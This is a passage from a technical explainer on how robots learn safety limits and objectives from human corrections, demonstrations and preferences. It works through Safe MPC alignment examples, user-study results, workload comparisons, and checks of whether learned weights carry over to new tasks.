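g(θ) = θ·φ(plan) − 1 < 0

The amount by which g is below zero, −g, is the safety margin. The robot combines the limit with the known task cost J into a single score:

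B = J − γ·ln(−g)

The last term is a logarithmic barrier. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the barrier grows without bound, so the best plan always stays inside the robot's current limit. If γ is 1, the barrier adds 0.7 at a margin of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01. A smaller γ lets the robot go closer to the limit before the barrier has much effect.

Jin, Mou and Pappas showed in 2021 that a robot can use a barrier to approximate a problem with limits by solving an easier one without them. The barrier also keeps each cut's boundary passing through the robot's guess, because the slopes of B are zero at the planned motion. With a hard limit, the boundary could miss the guess, as it can with the physical limits discussed earlier.

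### Two inequalities from one push

Suppose the cup robot's tray is at 20 cm, the cup is at 10 cm, and the person wants it to stay below 12.5 cm because of a shelf. The robot plans one step ahead, choosing the next height u in units of 10 cm. Its task cost is

J(u) = (u − 2)² + 3.5(u − 1)²

where the second term penalizes moving quickly. The limit has one weight, θu − 1 < 0, which keeps the cup below 1/θ. The person's weight is therefore 0.8. The robot knows only that θ is between 0, which means no limit, and 1, which means 10 cm. It guesses 0.5, or 20 cm. With γ = 0.16, it plans to raise the cup to 12 cm, and the person pushes down.

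Near the planned height, a downward push increases the task cost at a rate of 0.2. If the push lowers the person's total score, it must reduce their barrier faster than that:

0.16θ / (1 − 1.2θ) > 0.2

The denominator is the person's safety margin. Xie and colleagues assume that people correct the robot while its plan is still inside their limit, so the margin is positive and θ < 0.833. The robot can then multiply both sides of the inequality by the margin, which gives θ > 0.5.

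The direction of the push thus implies a limit of at most 20 cm, and its timing implies a limit of at least 12 cm. Together, these bounds leave a third of the original range. The next guess is the midpoint of what remains, 0.667, which corresponds to a limit of 15 cm.

For any number of weights, the two inequalities are

(a·∇J)·(−g) + γ·(a·∇g) < 0 and g < 0

where a is the correction. Both are linear in θ because g is, so the remaining set keeps its flat sides and the robot can choose the ellipsoid's centre as before. Varying γ between 0.01 and 10 made little difference to the number of corrections the pendulum needed.

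### When people correct too late

Suppose the person wants the cup to stay below 11.5 cm, which corresponds to a weight of 0.87. They push down while the cup is at 10 cm, which seems early enough. But the robot has already planned to go to 12 cm, and it assumes that this plan was within the person's limit. It therefore discards 0.87 and treats 12 cm as safe from then on. A late correction thus makes the robot permanently too permissive, which is more dangerous than making it too cautious.

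How early people have to act depends on how the engineer defines the features. The pendulum's limit applies only to the next state, 0.02 seconds ahead. In the drone game, the limit applies to a weighted sum of planned states starting five steps ahead, though people can see the planned path on the screen.

The inequality from the direction of the push would have kept the late person's weight, since 0.87 is greater than 0.5. The same holds whenever a late push makes the motion safer but worse at the task. A robot that expects late corrections could therefore ignore their timing. It would learn more slowly, but Xie and colleagues' proof of a maximum number of corrections uses only the inequality from direction.

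People are likely to make corrections late. Many participants in Wang and colleagues' study of block placement waited until the end of the motion. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in only when they noticed inefficiency or failure. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled.

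*MILE* (2025) offers an explanation for late interventions. It models people as intervening only if their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. How much better it must be depends on the effort of intervening. Someone who expects a drone to turn in time will wait, and may find out too late that it won't. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models such delays by assuming that people react immediately only to critical errors.

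Most of this evidence is about cases where a robot is stuck or inefficient and waiting does little harm. People probably react sooner when they see a collision coming. Xie and colleagues' user studies could have tested this but measured only success rates and numbers of corrections.

*Q-OIL* also gives a reason to doubt that corrections point in the right direction. The person's action would have led to more future reward than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The rest did not necessarily point the wrong way, because a correction can go too far in the right direction and end up worse than the robot's action.

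### What the emergency stop is for

A correction made after the robot has crossed the person's limit violates the timing assumption and can rule out the correct weights. Xie and colleagues therefore let the person stop the robot and restart it from a safe position. The robot learns nothing from the stop, which is meant to prevent further harm and also keeps invalid corrections out of the learning.

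This wastes information. If people stop the robot only after it crosses their limit, then g must be at least zero at that point, which gives another linear inequality. Suppose the cup robot has narrowed θ to between 0.5 and 0.833, and the person whose limit is 12.5 cm stops it at 13 cm. That implies θ ≥ 0.769, so the limit must be between 12 and 13 cm. This would also rule out the robot's current guess of 0.667.

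People may also press stop before the robot reaches their limit. The robot would then learn a limit that is too strict, which is a safer mistake than the one a late correction causes.

### The simulated pendulum and arm

The pendulum had to swing upright without violating a limit on a combination of its angle α and angular speed:

0.6·α + speed < 3

A program given the limit had a 30% chance of correcting the pendulum at each step when the pendulum was close to the limit but still inside it. Each of the ten runs ended once the learned weights were within 0.02 of the true ones, and 17 corrections were enough in every run.

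The second simulation used a two-jointed arm that had to reach its target through a narrow corridor between obstacles. The limit had five weights on smooth functions of the hand's position, and the method took 25 to 30 corrections to learn them to within 0.2 of their true values. Xie and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 69, so the method again needed far fewer corrections than its worst case.

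Both simulations satisfy the timing assumption by design. In another pendulum test, the researchers varied how far from the limit the corrections could begin. Safe MPC alignment stayed accurate throughout, while a method adapted from Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek's 2023 work on stop feedback failed when corrections could come well before the limit. The test did not include corrections after the limit.

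### The comparison with gradient matching

Xie and colleagues also compared their method with gradient matching, which treats the size of a correction as the exact steepness of the person's score. Over 50 runs on the pendulum, Safe MPC alignment needed 11.76 ± 2.14 corrections and gradient matching needed 240.38 ± 120.70.

This comparison is weak evidence about whether a correction's size is useful. The baseline used Adam, an optimiser that usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.02, at each update. If the baseline started from the same guess as the directional method, (−2, −2), the second weight had to increase by 3 to reach its true value of 1, which takes about 150 updates even if every one goes the right way. The baseline's best run took more than 160 corrections, close to this minimum.

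The sizes of the corrections, if accurate, contained far more information than the baseline used. Each exact slope gives a linear equation in the two weights, so two corrections from different states would normally be enough to calculate both. People could not provide such exact slopes, but with a program that could, a better baseline would have needed far fewer than 240 corrections.

### Fifteen people and two games

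Fifteen students at Arizona State University, 13 of them men, played two simulation games with a keyboard. They taught a drone to fly through a gate in one game and a Franka robot arm to move its gripper through a narrow slot in the other. Each person played ten trials of each game after two practice attempts.

A drone trial succeeded when the drone flew through the gate to its targets six times in a row without a collision. In the arm game, the gripper had to reach different targets without hitting the slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up.

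The same people then taught a real Franka arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They took hold of the arm to correct it, up to 15 times in each of five trials. The table gives averages and standard deviations across participants.

| Test | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 150 | 89.3% ± 7.7 | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Arm game | 150 | 89.3% ± 11.2 | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
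| Real arm, pouring | 75 | 84.0% ± 16.7 | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

About 16 trials in each game and 12 with the real arm failed, mostly because of the wrong corrections described earlier. Nobody taught the robots with another method, so the studies show that people can teach a limit with directional corrections, but not that this works better than the alternatives.

The limits in both games had 20 weights, and 16 corrections are far too few to determine them. Even if each correction had removed three quarters of the remaining set of possible weights, all 16 would have reduced the set's volume only as much as narrowing each weight's range to a third. As in Jin and colleagues' games, people stopped making corrections when the motion was good enough.

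This matters more for a limit than for a preference. The drone's targets were all higher than the gate, so it was always climbing, and most corrections came near the gate's top edge. The limit that Xie and colleagues mapped from the averaged learned weights matched the top edge but not the bottom one. They expect the drone to fail if given a target below the gate.

More varied targets would help, and the robot could choose them itself. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), a robot chooses the start and goal positions where a demonstration would reveal the most about an unknown limit. It learned the limit more accurately this way than with positions chosen at random. The same idea could work with corrections, but the robot would have to go where it is unsure what is safe.

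### Pouring water

The limit for the real arm used only the gripper's height and tilt, because the researchers found it hard to define one in terms of the moving water. They sealed the watering pot's nozzle during learning. Once the participant was satisfied with the motion, the researchers unsealed the nozzle and weighed the water that reached the sink.

In one trial, the arm would still have spilled water after two corrections. After three, it could pour into the sink, but the participant was unhappy with how it held the pot. The participant was satisfied after five.

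Xie and colleagues suggest that the real task needed fewer corrections because its limit was less strict and people could see the arm better than on a screen. They attribute the slightly lower success rate partly to inexperienced participants who were cautious around the hardware, and partly to noise and possible delays in recording the corrections.

A trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, even if the arm also spilled some on the floor. With a corrosive liquid, the kind of danger Xie and colleagues have in mind, the amount spilled would be the important measurement.

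### Remaining risks

The robot can behave unsafely while it learns, because the barrier keeps each plan inside the robot's current estimate of the limit, which may be wrong. In both games, the starting weights were deliberately cautious and kept the robot away from the gate or slot. People then had to loosen the limit, and in the example Xie and colleagues show, the gripper still hit the slot after four corrections. By 17 corrections, it reached all three targets without hitting the slot. The pendulum's first guess was too loose instead, allowing every combination of positive angle and speed.

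Sealing the nozzle is a sensible precaution, but some hazards have no harmless substitute. Other methods avoid dangerous examples altogether. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), for instance, applies such a method to collision avoidance for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

The guarantee also ensures, at best, only a limit that the person accepts as safe. Someone who thinks a gate is wider than it is can accept a limit that lets the drone hit the frame. A few successful runs may not reveal the mistake, because even a drone that crashes on 39% of its flights has about a 5% chance of completing six in a row.

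The method also depends on separating safety from the task in advance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises related methods for requiring this separation, because people's preferences can reflect an unknown mixture of objectives. Suppose the cup owner's limit is 30 cm, but they push the cup down from 12 cm because they prefer it lower. The robot attributes the push to safety, concludes that the limit is at most 20 cm, and discards the correct weight.

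Finally, the features must be able to express the limit. The drone's features were smooth bumps centred on a plane where the designers roughly knew the gate would be. They fade with distance from that plane, so they could hardly have represented an obstacle much further along the route. The arm game ignored collisions between the slot and any part of the arm other than the gripper, as the project page, *Drone Navigation Game*, also notes. A robot that learned this limit perfectly could therefore get its gripper through the slot and still hit the slot with its elbow. The boundary test could miss this problem, just as it can miss the vase in the earlier example.

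## Choosing between corrections, demonstrations and preferences

The owner of the cup robot could also teach it by carrying the cup across the table themselves, or by watching the robot carry it at two heights and picking the better one. Corrections, demonstrations and preferences all narrow down the same two weights, so the example shows how much each one can teach. How reliably people give each kind of input, and how much work that takes, depends on the people, and there is less evidence about this.

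### Three ways to teach the cup robot

Suppose the owner gives a perfect demonstration by carrying the cup at 8.33 cm. If the robot assumes that this is the best height, the slope of the owner's cost must be zero there:

1.667θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.333

One demonstration therefore reduces the whole rectangle of possible weights to the line that corrections can only approach. A second demonstration of the same task would add nothing. But if the owner raises the tray to 20 cm and demonstrates again, at 15 cm, the robot gets the line 3θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, which crosses the first line at the owner's exact weights, (0.5, −0.5).

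This precision depends on accurate demonstrations. If the owner moves the cup 7 mm too high, at 9 cm, the first line becomes 1.8θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.2, which no longer passes through the owner's weights. Combined with the perfect demonstration at the higher tray, it gives the weights (0.667, −1), so the second weight is double the owner's.

The robot should treat the demonstration as approximate. If it assumes the owner's hand is accurate to within 1 cm, it keeps all the weights that give heights between 8 and 10 cm, which fill 10% of the rectangle. Three corrections that each halve the rectangle would leave 12.5%. For this task, then, a slightly inaccurate demonstration rules out slightly more weights than three correct corrections, as long as the robot assumes the right margin of error.

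In a preference comparison, the robot carries the cup at 5 cm and at 10 cm, and the owner chooses between them. The owner prefers 10 cm, which gives 3θ₁ + 2θ₂ < 1 and leaves 26% of the rectangle. The opposite answer would have left 74%. If all the weights in the rectangle are equally likely, this comparison leaves an average of 61%, while the first directional correction leaves 50% whichever way the person pushes.

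| Input | What the robot concludes | Share of the rectangle left |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration at 8.33 cm, taken as exact | 1.667θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.333 | a line through the owner's weights |
| Demonstration at 9 cm, taken as exact | 1.8θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.2 | a line that misses them |
| Demonstration at 9 cm, trusted to within 1 cm | best height is 8 to 10 cm | 10% |
| 10 cm preferred to 5 cm | 3θ₁ + 2θ₂ < 1 | 26% |
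| Upward push at 5 cm | θ₁ + θ₂ < 1 | 50% |

### A correction is a comparison the person chooses

The robot could have asked a better question. If the owner prefers a height v to a lower height u, the cut is

(u + v)θ₁ + θ₂ < 2 − (u + v)

The cut depends only on the point halfway between the two heights. Preferring 10 cm to 5 cm gives the same cut as an upward push at 7.5 cm, and preferring 6 cm to 4 cm gives the same cut as one at 5 cm.

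This exact match holds because the cup robot's cost is quadratic in height, but something similar is true of any smooth cost. Suppose the two options are the robot's current plan u and the same plan with a slight nudge, u + εa. Preferring the nudge means that J(u + εa) is less than J(u). When ε is small, the difference between them is close to ε∇J·a, so dividing by ε leaves

∇J(u, θ*)·a < 0

Under the condition that Jin and colleagues place on directional corrections, giving one amounts to preferring a slightly nudged motion over the current one.

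The main difference is who chooses the comparison. When a person corrects a robot, they decide which input to change, when and in which direction, so the comparison is about something they noticed and cared about. When the robot asks for a preference, it can ask about whatever it has not yet learned. For example, the robot that raises a cup in two moves could show one motion that rises 2 cm and then 4 cm, and another that rises 3 cm twice. Both end at 6 cm, so the choice depends only on how the person trades off height on the way against effort. If they prefer the first motion, θ_effort is less than 2.5 times θ_height. Someone who corrects only the second move would never give the robot this information.

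The other difference is how often people get it wrong. Under the usual noisily rational model, the chance that someone picks the better of two motions is

1 / (1 + exp(−κ · difference in cost))

If κ is 20, the owner would prefer 5.1 cm to 5 cm only 55% of the time, because the two heights are almost equally good. They would prefer 6 cm to 4 cm 98% of the time, although both answers give nearly the same cut. Good preference questions therefore compare clearly different motions. The directional method treats even the preference for 5.1 cm over 5 cm as certain.

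That is less risky than it sounds, because someone who pushes the cup up at 5 cm is probably comparing that height with the one they have in mind, perhaps 8 cm, rather than with 5.1 cm. This works unless there is a hump between the current position and the intended one, as in the earlier laptop example.

A mistaken idea of the goal also affects corrections and comparisons less than demonstrations. If 8.3 cm is best but the owner believes 9 cm is, they will demonstrate 9 cm. But they will push the wrong way only if the robot is between 8.3 and 9 cm, and choose the wrong option only if the midpoint of the two options falls in that range.

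Mehta and Losey use comparisons to learn from all three kinds of input. For a demonstration, their robot creates slightly altered versions of the person's motion and trains a neural network to score the person's version higher. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected piece of motion above both the robot's original and slightly altered versions of the correction. For a preference, it compares only the two motions that the person saw.

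This method assumes more than a directional correction does. If the owner lifts the cup from 5 cm to 7 cm, the robot correctly learns that 7 cm is better than 5 cm. But it may also learn that 7 cm is better than 7.5 cm, which is false. The method suits people who finish their corrections, but it could mislead the robot when someone only nudges it part of the way.

### What simulated teachers show

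Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, built a robot that chooses whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference comparison or a yes-or-no rating. Before each question, it estimates which of the four would most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The teacher was a program that always gave its best answer.

On three simulated tasks, the robot asked for one demonstration and then almost only for preferences. In the fourth test, which had eight weights and did not allow demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 rounds and then switched to preferences. So corrections were most useful early on, when the robot had no demonstration to start from. However, these were magnitude corrections, because the robot learned that the whole corrected motion was better than its own.

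When every question started from the same situation, further demonstrations taught the robot little, because they were nearly identical to the first. The cup robot has the same problem when its tray stays at 10 cm.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also gave each kind of input a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a yes-or-no rating. With these costs, the robot asked for more ratings. But the costs were assumed rather than measured in people. The robot also divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, which shrinks the differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, but the robot will choose it if it provides more than 1.86 times as much information. If the same costs were expressed in units 60 times smaller, such as seconds instead of minutes, the factor would fall to 1.24. The robot's choice therefore depends on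 the unit used for cost, which should make no difference.

Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone or preferences alone in Mehta and Losey's simulations. Fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop, and each method got six inputs. Combining two corrections, two demonstrations and two preferences led to the best motions. Of the other options, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations did better than demonstrations alone, preferences alone, or preferences combined with either corrections or demonstrations. But the robot learned after every correction, whereas it received all the demonstrations before it learned anything. Some of the advantage of corrections may therefore come from the simulated person seeing the robot's latest attempt before giving the next input.

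In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. They trained a neural network on 10,000 examples of each kind. To produce a correction, they ran a skilled program from the same starting state as the original motion and kept the result only if it scored higher. No kind was best everywhere, but scores for groups of similar situations generally worked best, and other kinds often matched or beat the usual pairwise comparisons.

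Objectives learned from corrections and demonstrations agreed less with the true reward than those learned from other kinds of feedback. But this agreement was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policies performed, and some objectives that matched the true reward poorly still produced good policies.

Metz and colleagues also added comparable amounts of noise to each type of feedback. Comparisons and ratings lost more of their agreement with the true reward than scores for groups of situations did. With corrections, moderate noise sometimes led to better policies, perhaps because it stopped the network from relying on tiny differences between similar motions. Human errors may not have the same effect, since they are unlikely to follow the simple random pattern in these tests.

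### How much work people have to do

The number of inputs is a poor measure of effort. In the arm game described earlier, one participant needed only three key presses but had to watch four ten-second motions. In those 40 seconds, they could have watched two pairs of motions for preference comparisons. Someone able to perform the motion could have given four demonstrations. Three corrections are therefore not necessarily less work than two comparisons, though this estimate ignores the time for thinking and resetting the robot.

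Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) give an older, more extreme example in *Learning from Interventions*. They taught a car to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, but the expert also had to supervise the car the rest of the time. They point out that letting the person decide when to take over reduces the need to stay alert but does not eliminate it.

Physical and mental effort also differ. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) compared two groups of 12 people who taught a robot to carry coffee. One group chose between simulated motions. The other, from an earlier study by the same researchers, guided a real robot arm through new demonstrations to correct what it had learned wrongly. Both groups filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire on which higher scores mean more work.

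| Workload measure | Preferences | Corrective demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Choosing between motions clearly saved physical effort but showed little sign of saving mental effort. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), also found generally low workload, possibly because nobody was under time pressure. Its participants gave whole demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't measure how tiring it is to push a moving arm briefly.

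The effort of giving a demonstration depends heavily on the method. *DexDirect* (2026) reports an average workload of 2.01 when operators moved an arm by hand, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. Moving the arm by hand takes more physical effort, but the operator doesn't have to translate their own movements into the robot's. If an argument against demonstrations assumes remote control, it may therefore not apply to an arm that people can move by hand.

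Preferences aren't always easy to give either. In Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, 72 people taught a simulated lunar lander in four ways: flying it with a keyboard, giving a video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two videos, and using a slider to mark the best part of a video. Choosing between videos took longer than flying the lander, and people were less confident in their answers. Flying was also the most popular of the four.

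Marking the best part took the longest, and participants found it the most demanding and frustrating. Koppol and colleagues group corrections with marking because both require the person to decide which part of a motion deserves attention. But nobody in the study corrected a motion, so this is only weak evidence that corrections are hard. The lander also had only four possible actions, which made demonstrations unusually easy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends preferences partly because demonstrations are often difficult on robots with many joints, and warns that difficult questions can frustrate people.

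The number of comparisons can grow quickly if the robot doesn't choose them carefully. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, says that comparing every pair of options in one situation takes 153 comparisons, which is the number 18 options would require. Participants found it less burdensome to say or type what they thought of the robot's behaviour than to make pairwise comparisons.

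There is also some evidence that people dislike specifying magnitudes. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 people gave feedback while a robot arm rested against their arm or abdomen. Describing what they wanted was less mentally demanding than using controls to set a magnitude, and ten of the 11 preferred it. This fits the case for directional corrections, though participants were adjusting the robot's contact with their bodies, not pushing it towards a better path.

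### How reliable corrections are

The best recent data on errors come from *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people each watched a real robot arm place 64 blocks and could take hold of it whenever they thought it was going wrong. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

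People were more forgiving of the weak robot. They failed to correct 11% of its impending failures, compared with 3% for the competent robot. They also tended to correct the weak robot later. When the robot moved in an easily understood way, people stepped in with about 4% of the path left for the weak robot and about 15% left for the competent one. But they also interrupted the competent robot in 10% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the weak robot.

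These rates may be unreliable because they conflict with another figure in the paper. If people missed 11% of the weak robot's 48 failures, about a quarter of the trials they left alone would have been failures, but the reported figure is 4%.

Missed corrections only delay learning, because the directional method learns nothing when the person does nothing. An unnecessary correction is riskier because it can make the robot discard the person's weights. If people become more demanding as a robot improves, unnecessary corrections would become more common late in learning. The study doesn't test this, since each participant saw only one level of competence.

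Wang and colleagues also found that corrections requiring more physical effort tended to be more precise, although the relationship was weak. This suggests that precision takes effort, which is a reason not to ask for it when the robot only needs the correction's direction.

No published study appears to have compared directional corrections, demonstrations and preferences by having the same people teach the same task all three ways. Jin and colleagues' user study compared directional corrections only with magnitude corrections.

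The nearest comparison is Yang and colleagues' study of typed phrases. Participants rated behaviour learned from the phrases 23.9% higher on average than behaviour learned from preferences. Pushes might do less well, because a phrase names the feature that matters and a push does not.

### Starting with a demonstration

People can combine these inputs, usually starting with a demonstration. The DemPref method, from *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), roughly estimates the weights from demonstrations, then refines the estimate with preference questions. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, cites a proof by Bıyık and colleagues that this order is optimal.

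Intuitively, demonstrations should come before preference questions because a demonstration is equally informative early or late, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one. Directional corrections also become more useful once the robot has a reasonable plan, because people can then correct the details. This suggests that corrections should come after a demonstration too, although the proof covers only preferences.

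Corrections are convenient only when the robot's motion is already close to what the person wants. Mehta and Losey saw this in a study with 15 participants and a real robot arm. With two methods that relied on demonstrations, participants could correct part of the robot's motion instead of giving another full demonstration. But after two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they kept demonstrating the whole task.

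In the same study, participants taught the arm with Mehta and Losey's combined method, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The arm moved better with this method than with two of the three alternatives on all three tasks, and better than with the third on one task. But participants did not find it significantly easier to give feedback this way, and they did not clearly favor using several kinds of feedback. The whole process took about 10 minutes with the combined method and more than 15 with two of the alternatives. The extra time went into training the robot's policy, so the difference doesn't show which inputs are quicker to give.

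A flawed demonstration can also leave the robot confident in the wrong objective. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup away from a laptop may forget to keep it away from a person. Merker and colleagues handle this by sorting features into three groups. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught it about features the person controlled well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks preference questions, which automatically focus on the neglected features because their weights are still uncertain.

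In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with starting from the demonstrations unchanged. The method also helped in a study with twelve people. Telling them which feature the robot was unsure about improved the results and lowered their workload. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features in this study, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to sort them itself.

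When simulated teachers attended only to the neglected feature, the results eventually got worse, because their answers no longer showed how to balance it against the other features. One participant likewise wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. A directional correction avoids this problem because it has to lower the person's whole cost.

Adding more kinds of feedback does not always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the objectives learned from all six kinds, the result matched the best single kind in one running task but was no better than average in a walking task.

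### Matching the method to the person and the robot

A demonstration is the best way to start if the person can perform the task, even roughly. The robot can learn as much from it as from several corrections, without having to make bad attempts first. Demonstrations suit an arm that people can move by hand, but not a quadrotor whose user can't fly it or an arm whose user can't move it.

Corrections require less skill than demonstrations, but the person still has to know which way to push. They might see that a quadrotor is flying badly without knowing which command would help. Choosing the better of two motions is then easier, provided they differ enough for the person to tell which is better. When the motions look almost the same, the person's stated preference is close to a guess. The robot can choose pairs with clearer differences if it has a large enough range of motions to choose from.

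Safety also affects the choice. To correct a real robot, a person has to let it start a motion that may be wrong, and may have to reach towards a moving arm. With a knife or a fast vehicle, it may be better to show the planned motion on a screen and collect corrections there, as Jin and colleagues did with their games. Asking for preferences also requires caution if the robot performs both options. Merker and colleagues showed theirs in simulation because it would have been unsafe for the robot to carry out arbitrary motions. People can also answer preference questions when it suits them, whereas they have to make a correction during a task in time.

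The directional method needs a model of the robot's dynamics, while learning from preferences doesn't, because the robot can measure the features of two complete motions and compare the totals. If the model is poor, preferences are the safer choice, although the robot still needs some way to plan with the weights it learns.

None of the three kinds of input makes up for a missing feature. Mehta and Losey gave DemPref one demonstration and ten preferences from each of 500 simulated people, but left out one of the three features that mattered. The robot's performance got worse with more preferences, because it fit every answer to the two features it had. Their method, which learns an objective without fixed features, did better than feature-based methods when features were missing. When the robot knew all the features, the feature-based methods usually did as well or better.

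## Checking that the learned objective is the person's own

People usually stop teaching when the robot's motion looks right, whichever kind of feedback they give. Their stopping is good evidence that the motion is acceptable on the task they have been watching, but much weaker evidence that the robot has learned their weights. It is also little evidence of how the robot will behave when the task changes, though a robot with slightly wrong weights may still do well on a new task.

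### The right height with the wrong weights

A long session of corrections leaves the cup robot with a thin wedge of possible weights, all of which lead it to plan a height of 8.3 cm. The table shows the plans that four of these weights produce when someone raises the tray. The second row uses the person's own weights, and the third uses the weights that the robot's guess approaches if the person keeps correcting the robot.

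| Weights | Tray at 10 cm | Tray at 20 cm | Tray at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.333) | 8.3 cm | 18.3 cm | 28.3 cm |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 8.3 cm | 15.0 cm | 21.7 cm |
| (0.7, −0.83) | 8.3 cm | 14.2 cm | 20.1 cm |
| (1.4, −2) | 8.3 cm | 12.5 cm | 16.7 cm |

With the tray at 20 cm, the weights in the first row put the cup 3.3 cm too high. Under the person's objective, the extra cost is 0.167, which is as bad as the robot's 5 cm plan before any corrections.

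For weights in the wedge, raising the tray by 10 cm raises the planned height by 10/(1 + θ₁) cm. Corrections made with the tray at 10 cm give no information about how the planned height changes with the tray's height.

Preference comparisons on the same task wouldn't tell these objectives apart either. With the tray at 10 cm, each is a parabola with its lowest point at 8.3 cm, so they all rank heights by distance from 8.3 cm. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of ambiguity for demonstrations and comparisons, and they point out that several rewards often fit even unlimited data equally well.

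### Teaching in more than one situation

Corrections with the tray at 20 cm do separate these weights. With a guess of (0.7, −0.83), the robot plans a height of 14.2 cm, and the person pushes up. If we treat the wedge as a line, this correction removes the half where θ₁ is above 0.7. With its next guess, (0.35, −0.25), the robot plans 15.7 cm, and the person pushes down. After these two corrections, the remaining weights give planned heights between 14.2 and 15.7 cm for the higher tray, compared with 12.5 to 18.3 cm before.

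The new situation has to be different enough. With the tray at 11 cm, the plans in the wedge would differ by only 6 mm, and the person might not notice a mistake. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly finds that a learner working from demonstrations has to observe at least two experts who share a reward but act in sufficiently different environments.

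*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a problem with the same structure as the cup robot's. The person has a fixed reward that applies to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and each task adds a known reward of its own, such as one for parking successfully. If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find the fixed reward by binary search, adjusting the task's reward until the person's behaviour switches, much as someone could move the cup's tray to find out how the preferred height responds. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

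A household robot rarely gets to choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues show that, for tasks arriving in any order, the robot makes at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) noticeable mistakes, where d is the number of weights and ε is the loss the person tolerates. The robot may never identify the weights, but it doesn't need to if it keeps getting similar tasks. For example, the cup robot's ambiguity doesn't affect someone whose tray always stays at 10 cm.

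In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, whose analysis includes corrections, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment would remove. The choice of environment also matters, since in their example with two grid layouts, the learned reward worked in both only when it was taught in a particular one of them.

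They then generated 50 environments in each of two simulated domains and held out ten for testing. A program that knew the true reward chose the most informative environments and the most informative feedback within them. When it gave only corrections, the learned reward led to no loss on the held-out environments in one domain and almost none in the other. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. The program's corrections came from about seven environments in each domain and the random ones from seven to eight, so the program's advantage came from choosing well rather than using more environments.

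Larian and colleagues' corrections were complete improved motions without errors, and a real teacher wouldn't know which situations were informative. The robot could help by choosing the situations itself. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the robot first asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then asks for one wherever the best behaviour depends most on combinations of weights it has not yet learned. This method produced rewards as transferable as those from other methods, with as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations.

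Nobody appears to have tried this with directional corrections, but the set of remaining weights makes it easy. The cup robot could compare the plans that these weights produce at each tray height. The plans differ by 5.8 cm with the tray at 20 cm and by 11.7 cm with the tray at 30 cm, so the person would find corrections easiest to get right with the tray at its highest.

### A driving test for objectives

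The simplest check is to run the robot on tasks not used for teaching and let the person judge the results. The tasks have to include the kinds of changes the robot will meet later. For any weights, the cup robot's planned height changes linearly with the tray's height, so a plan that is within 1 cm of what the person wants with the tray at 10 cm and at 20 cm is also within 1 cm at every tray height in between. But a plan that is 1 cm too low with the tray at 10 cm and 1 cm too high with it at 20 cm would be 3 cm too high with it at 30 cm.

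In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for tests that need fewer trials. They call a robot ε-aligned in an environment if, from any starting state, its behaviour scores within ε of the best possible under the person's reward. By this definition, all four lists of weights in the table are aligned while the tray stays at 10 cm.

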